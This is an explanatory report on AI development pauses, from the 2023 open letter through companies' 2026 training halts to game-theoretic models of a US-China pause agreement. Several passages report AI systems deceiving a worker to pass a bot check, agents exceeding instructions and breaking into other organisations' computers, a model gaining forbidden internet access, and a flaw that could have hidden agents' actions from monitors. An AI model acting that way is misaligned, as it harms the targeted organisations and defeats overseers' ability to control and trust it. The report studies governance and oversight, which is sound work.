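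Some critics denied that AI was becoming dangerously powerful and accused the signatories of exaggerating what language models could do. The institute accepted that it might be wrong, but said it knew of no natural barrier to AI as capable as the best humans at almost any task. It also cited a 2022 study in which a model designed to find drugs proposed chemical weapons, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, in which the model tricked a worker into solving an online check meant to keep bots out. These cases show that such systems can be misused or can deceive people, but not that the next model would be uncontrollable. The argument for pausing therefore rested more on the size of the possible harm than on proof that it was close.

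### What the companies did

On 13 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He said an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. He agreed with parts of the letter but thought it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

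Altman described OpenAI's schedule but did not promise to keep to it. He gave no date before which training would not start and offered outsiders no way to check. The letter also covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, whether or not it was called GPT-5. In The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), he says the company was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out.

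A gap between large training runs can also be routine. Business Insider quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and its release. A laboratory could therefore go half a year without training a larger model because it was testing and selling the last one. Even if OpenAI trained nothing more powerful than GPT-4 before late September, it would have done so by coincidence rather than to comply with the call. The Soviet Union's nuclear test halt of March 1958 had a similar weakness, because it came just after an intensive series of tests.

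Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) described the pause as "more like a firing gun". Google announced in May that it was already training its next major model, Gemini. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. Neither clearly surpassed GPT-4, so training them may not have conflicted with the letter, but the releases show that competition had not slowed. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, also in July, less than four months after signing the letter (Fortune, 2023). In September, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

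The companies were more willing to acknowledge the danger than to stop. On 30 May, Altman and other industry leaders who had not signed the pause letter endorsed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. The statement, given in full in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023), says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it committed the signatories to nothing. The Future of Life Institute supported the statement but complained the same day, in *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

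### September 2023

The Future of Life Institute treated 22 September as the expiry date and issued a statement the day before, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). It called on governments to register large concentrations of computing power, set up rigorous audits, and require a licence to deploy a powerful system, but it did not ask for another six months. It also published questions for the companies about their risks and safeguards. The main demands largely repeated the April brief, but they had now replaced the pause as the main request.

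| Date in 2023 | What the institute wanted to stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| April | Scaling up the most powerful systems | Until laboratories have protocols that make them safe beyond a reasonable doubt |
| 30 May | Developing systems that significantly exceed the state of the art | No length given |
| 21 September | Deploying powerful systems without a licence | Until the developer proves the system safe, secure and ethical |

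Under the March letter, a company might have resumed training after six months, whereas under a licensing law it would have to wait until a regulator approved its system, however long that took. But the September proposal would license deployment, and a company can train a dangerous model without deploying it. The institute's May recommendations had addressed this by also calling for audits before large training runs.

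Tegmark thought safety standards would themselves produce a pause, because companies would have to wait until they could meet them. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He said companies were racing for money, and compared them to drivers heading towards a cliff in thick fog because there was a fortune just over the edge. Many of them, he said, also expected to use the power they gained to stop the rivals behind them.

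This account of the letter's purpose came after the pause had failed to happen, whereas the March FAQ had called a pause by the companies the "central hope". Two earlier statements give the account some support. Pichai guessed in March that the organisers probably meant to start a conversation, and Musk said in June that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to pause. The account would also help explain why the organisers left the terms for measurement, verification and resumption so vague, since a public appeal needs less detail than an agreement that companies intend to follow.

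### Effects on debate and policy

The letter attracted much attention, but its influence on policy is hard to isolate. In its September statement, the institute pointed to hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, and polls showing public concern. Tegmark cited a recent poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* says the letter helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI.

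ChatGPT and GPT-4 were spreading quickly at the same time and would have drawn politicians' attention anyway. A poll taken in September can't show how much of the concern came from the letter. The clearest direct link is small. According to the FAQ, UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used the letter to urge its members to act faster on its AI ethics principles.

Even some signatories were disappointed. The psychologist Gary Marcus said that six months of talk and photo opportunities had produced no new laws. The White House did persuade leading companies to make voluntary safety commitments, but Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called them "not nearly up to the task". He now saw a British summit on AI safety, due in November, as the best chance of slowing development. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done harm.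 He accused its organisers of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed.

The Future of Life Institute had given up on voluntary restraint by the letter's first anniversary. It argued in *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) that even companies that took safety seriously would consider a pause only once their experiments had become clearly dangerous, and that lawmakers would have to impose safety on them.

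## Pauses AI companies imposed on themselves, 2020–2026

Some companies had voluntarily suspended AI products before the 2023 letter. On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition service, Rekognition, for one year. Researchers had found that the service made more mistakes with darker-skinned women, a finding Amazon disputed. Amazon said it hoped Congress would use the year to write rules. Congress didn't, and in May 2021, a few weeks before the halt was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice".

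Amazon's extension of the halt set no end date and stated no condition for lifting it. Amazon could resume sales whenever it chose, and only Amazon had a full list of its police customers. The halt probably cost Amazon little, since police forces made up a tiny part of its business, whereas the pauses of 2026 affected work that AI companies depend on.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and set safeguards for each. Anthropic promised that if a model became capable enough for a higher level before that level's safeguards were ready, the company would pause training or delay release until they were.

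Under its policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training a model if tests showed that it could give someone substantial help with a biological weapon. Training could not have resumed until the company could protect the model from theft and misuse, even if that took a year and rivals overtook it. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

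Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic now promises to hold back only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. A delay ends when Anthropic can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or when it has used up its lead. With a two-month lead, Anthropic might therefore wait two months and then continue without having contained the risk.

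The change follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, but it makes the promise weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had exceeded their instructions and in some cases broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was the most severe event OpenAI had seen. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

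| What stopped | Trigger | Announced length | Lifting condition | Who checked | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and early signs of a new model's hacking ability | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring | OpenAI | Apparently by 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | None | Tested safeguards and more evidence that its models behave as intended | OpenAI | 28 August |
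| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, from 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | None | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | 1 October, disclosed on 23 October |
| Anthropic: outside tests of hacking ability, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Unclear | Anthropic | Exact date unclear |
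| Anthropic: first-stage training of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with progress on safety and security | Anthropic | Still on hold in early December |

The August pause was only partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training.

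Only one slowdown that summer clearly followed from a rule the company had written in advance. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in 2023, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. For the wider training pauses, OpenAI wrote new requirements as it went along.

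### Late announcements and a disputed date

Shepparton News reported that OpenAI announced the two-week halt when it was apparently already over, and did not answer questions about when it had begun. Outsiders therefore could not monitor whether the company was keeping to it.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident behind the September pause to 2 September. But OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which means the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's date is probably a slip for 20 September, since otherwise OpenAI would have carried on for eighteen days after the incident before pausing.

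The public heard about this halt on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it had resumed training. For four weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought its most advanced training was on hold, though the pause was in force for only the first six days. Eisenhower, by contrast, had promised notice before any new American nuclear test.

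### What outsiders reviewed

Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. The company also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

Two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They published their findings on 22 October, the day before OpenAI disclosed the restart. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting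 its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs.

The pilot reviewed OpenAI's defences, and although the repairs may well be sound, neither group is reported to have approved restarting training. METR had also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and published its account on 26 August, two days before OpenAI restarted its largest run. That investigation covered what the agents had done in July, not whether the new safeguards worked.

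A similar gap had appeared in April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

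### The companies' case

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes the company made while work was on hold, including stricter isolation of research systems from the internet and from one another. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded Astra. Monitoring increases the computing power used to run these models by roughly 20 percent.

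The new system also has its own very short pause. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) described the stop as automatic. Either way, a researcher who wants to continue has to show that nothing is wrong.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports test results. In a simulation based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a score of zero doesn't rule out a small risk. If OpenAI had run 100 tests, a model that misbehaved 3 percent of the time would have had about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. The pause also accounts for only part of the improvement, because OpenAI attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running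 lines of research.

A self-imposed pause can start and end faster than one imposed by a government. OpenAI restricted some work immediately after the July attack, without waiting for a legislature or regulator. It can also restart as soon as it has fixed a problem. The American pause on virus research, by contrast, lasted more than three years, mostly because officials were slow to finish the rules. Altman said "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", and the pauses did delay OpenAI's research.

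Events in September weaken the case for the August pause. Only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements, a research model got internet access it should not have had. The company says it contained the incident, which suggests that its monitoring helped, but its requirements for restarting were not strict enough to prevent it. On 28 September, news came that OpenAI was also holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The decision was costly for the company and shows that employees can sometimes stop a release. It also suggests that the earlier Astra model's good test results did not carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra.

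### The critics' case

Critics object that OpenAI decided when to resume, even though it had the most to gain from resuming. It wrote the requirements, judged that it had met them, and restarted. The flu researchers who ended their own pause in 2013 had the same conflict of interest, but they asked colleagues in countries without settled rules to keep waiting.

A company can restart too early even if it estimates the danger honestly. Suppose another week of pausing would cost it $500 million in lost sales and lower the chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points. The accident would do $1 trillion of damage, of which the company would have to pay $100 billion. The extra week would reduce the expected damage by $1 billion, but the company's share of that is only $100 million, so it restarts even though society would be better off if it waited.

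The company also controls most of the evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded this in September, writing of its risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) took the remark as an admission that a report hundreds of pages long may still be incomplete, in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, notes that outsiders can't easily fill the gaps by watching data centres from a distance.

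Companies can answer that an accident would hurt them badly too, but this only reduces their conflict of interest. They can also answer that nobody outside knows their systems well enough to decide when those systems are safe, but that is a reason to give outsiders better access. Both companies promised to do so in September, when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

### Anthropic's delay

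Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest share offering on record. Eleven days later, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said no incident had prompted the delay.

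UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, this one had a planned end date, a condition, and a rule for what happens if the date arrives before the condition is met. The weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether the condition is met. Outsiders also can't tell from the announcement whether the company would have been ready to start in November.

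The company says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time.

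Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If a company needed 120 days to build each model and did no work during the wait, it could complete about six models in two years with no wait, five with a 14-day wait and three with a 90-day wait. In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait.

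Even so, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would also make that judgment itself.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants them to check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built.

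METR's right to publish may matter as much as its access. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

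METR used its access quickly, reporting in November that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

Security professionals disagreed about how much six people could do. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the resident examiners regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expected six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week".

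The evaluators are also not fully independent, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. When Anthropic decides in January whether to start pretraining, METR should be well placed to say publicly whether the safeguards are ready, but none of the reported terms would let METR delay the start.

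## Proposals for a negotiated AI pause, 2025–2026: length, restart and monitoring

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone because it expected less careful rivals to continue. A negotiated pause would bind both the United States and China, and each would monitor the other. Researchers published two detailed designs for such an agreement, one in November 2025 and one in July 2026, but neither is in force. The first would last until developers can build advanced AI safely, and the second would follow a timetable.

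### A halt, a timetable or a slower pace

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The halt would last until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and presumably decide when to lift the halt. If its decisions required both countries' consent, either could keep the halt in place.

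The treaty prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would ban another run of that size, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and algorithms keep improving. The treaty also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

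The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, written by a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is a scenario that ends with superintelligence in 2040. It recommends a course called Plan A. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* sets out the timetable. In 2029 the United States and China stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. From 2030 to 2035 they let AI improve under a shared ceiling, up to the level of top human experts. They hold it there until 2040 while researchers learn to build AI that reliably does what people intend, and then relax the limits if they have confirmed that doing so is safe.

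Plan A has both a date and a condition for lifting the pause, and the condition seems to take precedence. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, treats 2040 as an estimate in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He would let superintelligence wait until 2100 if necessary. But he would first want governments to give some powers to AI systems they had good reason to trust, including the final say over nuclear weapons, because he expects an agreement between rival governments to break down if it lasts for decades.

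An open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Dario Amodei's September essay called for slowing AI development rather than stopping it. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments that month, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed. A slowdown avoids the need to certify that restarting is safe, but it requires someone to keep judging what pace is too fast.

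| Proposal | Length | Who would decide on a restart | What others would monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | Presumably the Executive Council | Chips, training runs and research |
| Plan A | 2035 to 2040, or longer if safety is unconfirmed | The United States and China | Chips, data centres and training runs, with all research public |
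| Amodei's September essay | No full stop | Nobody, because work continues | Whether companies follow their stated safety practices |

### What inspectors would check

The treaty draft and Plan A both rely on tracking chips. Under Plan A, factories would send new chips only to licensed customers. The two governments would also track down existing chips and move them into data centres that the other side could audit. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project thinks the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to others. The group calculates that if China secretly trained a military AI on the remaining 1.5 percent, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

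The treaty's lower limits would be harder to police. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand chips would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 23 days, and a hundred would reach it in under eight months. Inspectors would have to find clusters far smaller than the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply chain records with power consumption data, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

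Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing, ideally without seeing the owner's secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one method, in which devices on the data centre's network cables record the traffic and the operator commits to the records so that it can't alter them later. Inspectors then choose some of the records at random and examine them on computers with no outside connection, where they can rerun the work and compare the results.

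If 1 percent of the records concealed forbidden training, a random check of 300 records would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing all of them. The method depends on every chip being on the monitored network, since an undeclared chip in a warehouse leaves no records to sample.

Verification technology is at an early stage. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one or two years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) argues that early research could make inspections cheaper and less of a security risk, but he expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with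 China to prepare verification measures.

### Computing power that piles up during a pause

One objection to a pause is that companies would keep building data centres while it lasted. When it ended, they could use all the new computing power at once, and AI might improve faster than if nobody had paused. Researchers call this unused capacity a compute overhang.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, gives numbers for how large the jump might be. Gan assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, but that four times as much compute only doubles the speed of research. The table applies these assumptions to pauses that begin when AI automates machine learning engineering.

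| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Speed of research at restart | Time from restart to the second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× | 18 months |
| 1 year | 4× | 2× | 11.2 months |
| 2 years | 16× | 4× | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 64× | 8× | 3.6 months |

A two-year pause would therefore delay the second point by only about a year. Society would also have about six months, instead of eighteen, to adjust to the same changes.

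One reply is to cap compute as well, which would prevent the overhang but also limit the chips available to ordinary users. A cap would be a particular problem for Plan A, which promises citizens a dividend that rises with compute production, from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The two governments could impose a cap through the plan's control over new chips, but a strict cap would weaken the plan's economic appeal.

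Another reply is that safety research can continue during the pause. In Gan's model, a year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. The chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 27 percent after a joint one-year pause and 7 percent after two years. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the second point. If the other country then continues to the same point with weaker safety work, a two-year pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

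Gan's risk estimates don't settle the argument about the overhang, because the model assigns training risk to each gain in ability, regardless of how fast the gain comes. A sprint after the pause looks slightly safer in one respect, since the world spends less time with each dangerous AI system. Addressing the concern about the sprint itself would require a model in which speed adds to the risk.

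A restart in stages would address the jump more directly. After a two-year pause, a laboratory in Gan's model could match its old pace with about 3 percent of its compute, instead of the usual 50 percent. Regulators could allow that share at first and raise it as test results came in. Plan A uses a similar method before the pause, with both countries raising a common ceiling on ability at the same rate. During a staged restart, however, a laboratory that broke the compute limit could still quadruple its speed at once, so the overhang would make cheating more tempting until the stages were complete.

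### How long a rival needs to catch up

Extra compute also makes a pause harder to enforce. Gan considers a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both stop improving their AI, the gap stays the same. But if the follower secretly resumes, it can use all the compute that has accumulated since the pause began.

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, twice its six-month lag, because it gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. As it closes the gap, it has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. Compute growth speeds up that research, so the catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year of pausing and 5.74 months after two years.

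The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within this time. If inspectors take ten months to detect a secret programme, they would find one launched at the start of the pause soon enough, but one launched a year later would overtake the leader before they found it.

### Deriving the 6.89-month limit

Whether the follower cheats depends on what it would gain and how likely it is to be caught. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the most powerful AI, and assumes that they share control equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

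| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race. Suppose monitoring produces on average *m* findings a month against a cheating country, which has to stay hidden for *w* months. It escapes detection with probability e^(−*mw*) and gets 3.2. Otherwise the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Compliance pays at least as well if

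2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*), which simplifies to *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

This is the deterrence condition. The less time there is to catch a cheat, the more monitoring it takes to deter one.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each than racing, so neither will pay more than that, and *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. This is the participation condition. Both conditions can hold only if

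*w* ≥ 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

If the leader can respond as soon as it finds out, the time available is simply the follower's catch-up time.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time, months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
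| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of monitoring strong enough to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of the pause, and both countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but neither government would agree to the monitoring required.

In this model, the monitoring required at the start of the pause would make cheating unprofitable on average, but a follower that cheated would still have a 68 percent chance of succeeding before being caught. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the countries would pay for. Such an agreement would do little to reassure a government that feared even one successful breakout.

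### What would lengthen or shorten the agreement

The last month in which the countries would still cooperate is sensitive to several of Gan's assumptions.

| Change to the example | Shortest catch-up time that works | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never starts |
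| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 months | Never starts |
| The countries are equal in compute and ability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 6.89 months | 12.4 |

Halving the monitoring cost doubles the monitoring each country will pay for, so they can deter cheating in half the time. Doubling the cost raises the required catch-up time above the 12 months available at the start. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. A cap that stopped the follower's compute from growing would keep its catch-up time from falling, which would remove both the time limit and the overhang.

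Chip tracking might achieve part of this without a cap. Gan assumes that a secret programme's compute grows with the country's total, but if auditors tracked every new chip, a hidden programme would have only the chips it started with. A government could still openly seize its audited data centres. The AI Futures Project proposes deterring this through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side puts its newest computers where the other could destroy them.

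Matched safety research makes pausing more valuable. Gan's simulations suggest that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe by about a third over a 36-month pause. If the risk when both countries pause falls from 10 to 6.8 percent, the payoff from pausing rises from 2.5 to about 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting, and each country will pay more for monitoring. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research adds no more than 27 percent to the cost.

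Rivals with equal compute have less time to respond. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind relies on its own research and catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country will pay for at the original cost, though both would at half that cost.

If the rivals are equal in ability too, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so the question becomes how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. Let it be Δ months of progress at full speed. A country that cheats in month *d* of the pause gains such a lead in

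12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−*d*/12)] months.

For a 12-month lead, this gives 12 months at the start, 7.02 months after one year and 3.86 after two. If a six-month lead is enough, the pause never starts, because six months is less than 6.89 months. This matters for Plan A, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders before the pause.

### What the end date does

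A scheduled restart limits what a country can gain by cheating. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 4.2 months by month 31.8, when 4.2 months of the pause remain. A country that starts cheating after that can't overtake the leader before the leader restarts.

Cheating becomes a problem earlier in Gan's model than in the ten-year prisoner's dilemma, where the problem starts with the last year. At the original monitoring cost, the countries would not pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating between months 18.9 and 31.8, when a breakout still has time to succeed.

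A shorter pause could avoid that gap. A follower that starts cheating at month 18.9 needs 6.89 months to catch up with the leader, so a pause of just under 26 months would end before the follower could overtake. With the same inputs, a five-year pause would have a gap of about three years. This is only a rough warning for Plan A, which pauses at a more advanced stage than Gan's example and audits new chips.

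A country can also gain from cheating without overtaking anyone. If the follower secretly starts work in the last three months, it will be closer to the leader when the race resumes than it was before. Gan assigns no payoff to this outcome, so the payoffs can't show whether the parties would keep to the pause until the end. Gan suggests a longer agreement could require faster detection as time passes or bring the restart forward.

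### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan is the sole author of the preprint and used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the output. Month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan writes that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The model assumes that findings are always true and public, and it includes the cost of inspections but not the secrets they might expose.

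The result changes greatly if the payoffs use the risks from Gan's own simulations. In the main version, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than restart. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the countries can then cooperate only until month 10.4. If AI is less dangerous, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe for a country developing it at full speed, pausing is worth less and cooperation ends almost immediately.

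Being overtaken may also matter less than Gan assumes. Even if the follower cheated from the first day of the 36-month pause and the leader waited until it ended, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6. The breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military confrontation.

The general argument is more robust than the dates. In every version Gan tests where the countries have any time to respond at the start, they have less after two years. This is because compute grows while AI stands still, so equal gaps in ability at the start and end of a pause don't imply equal security.

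### When only one country slows down

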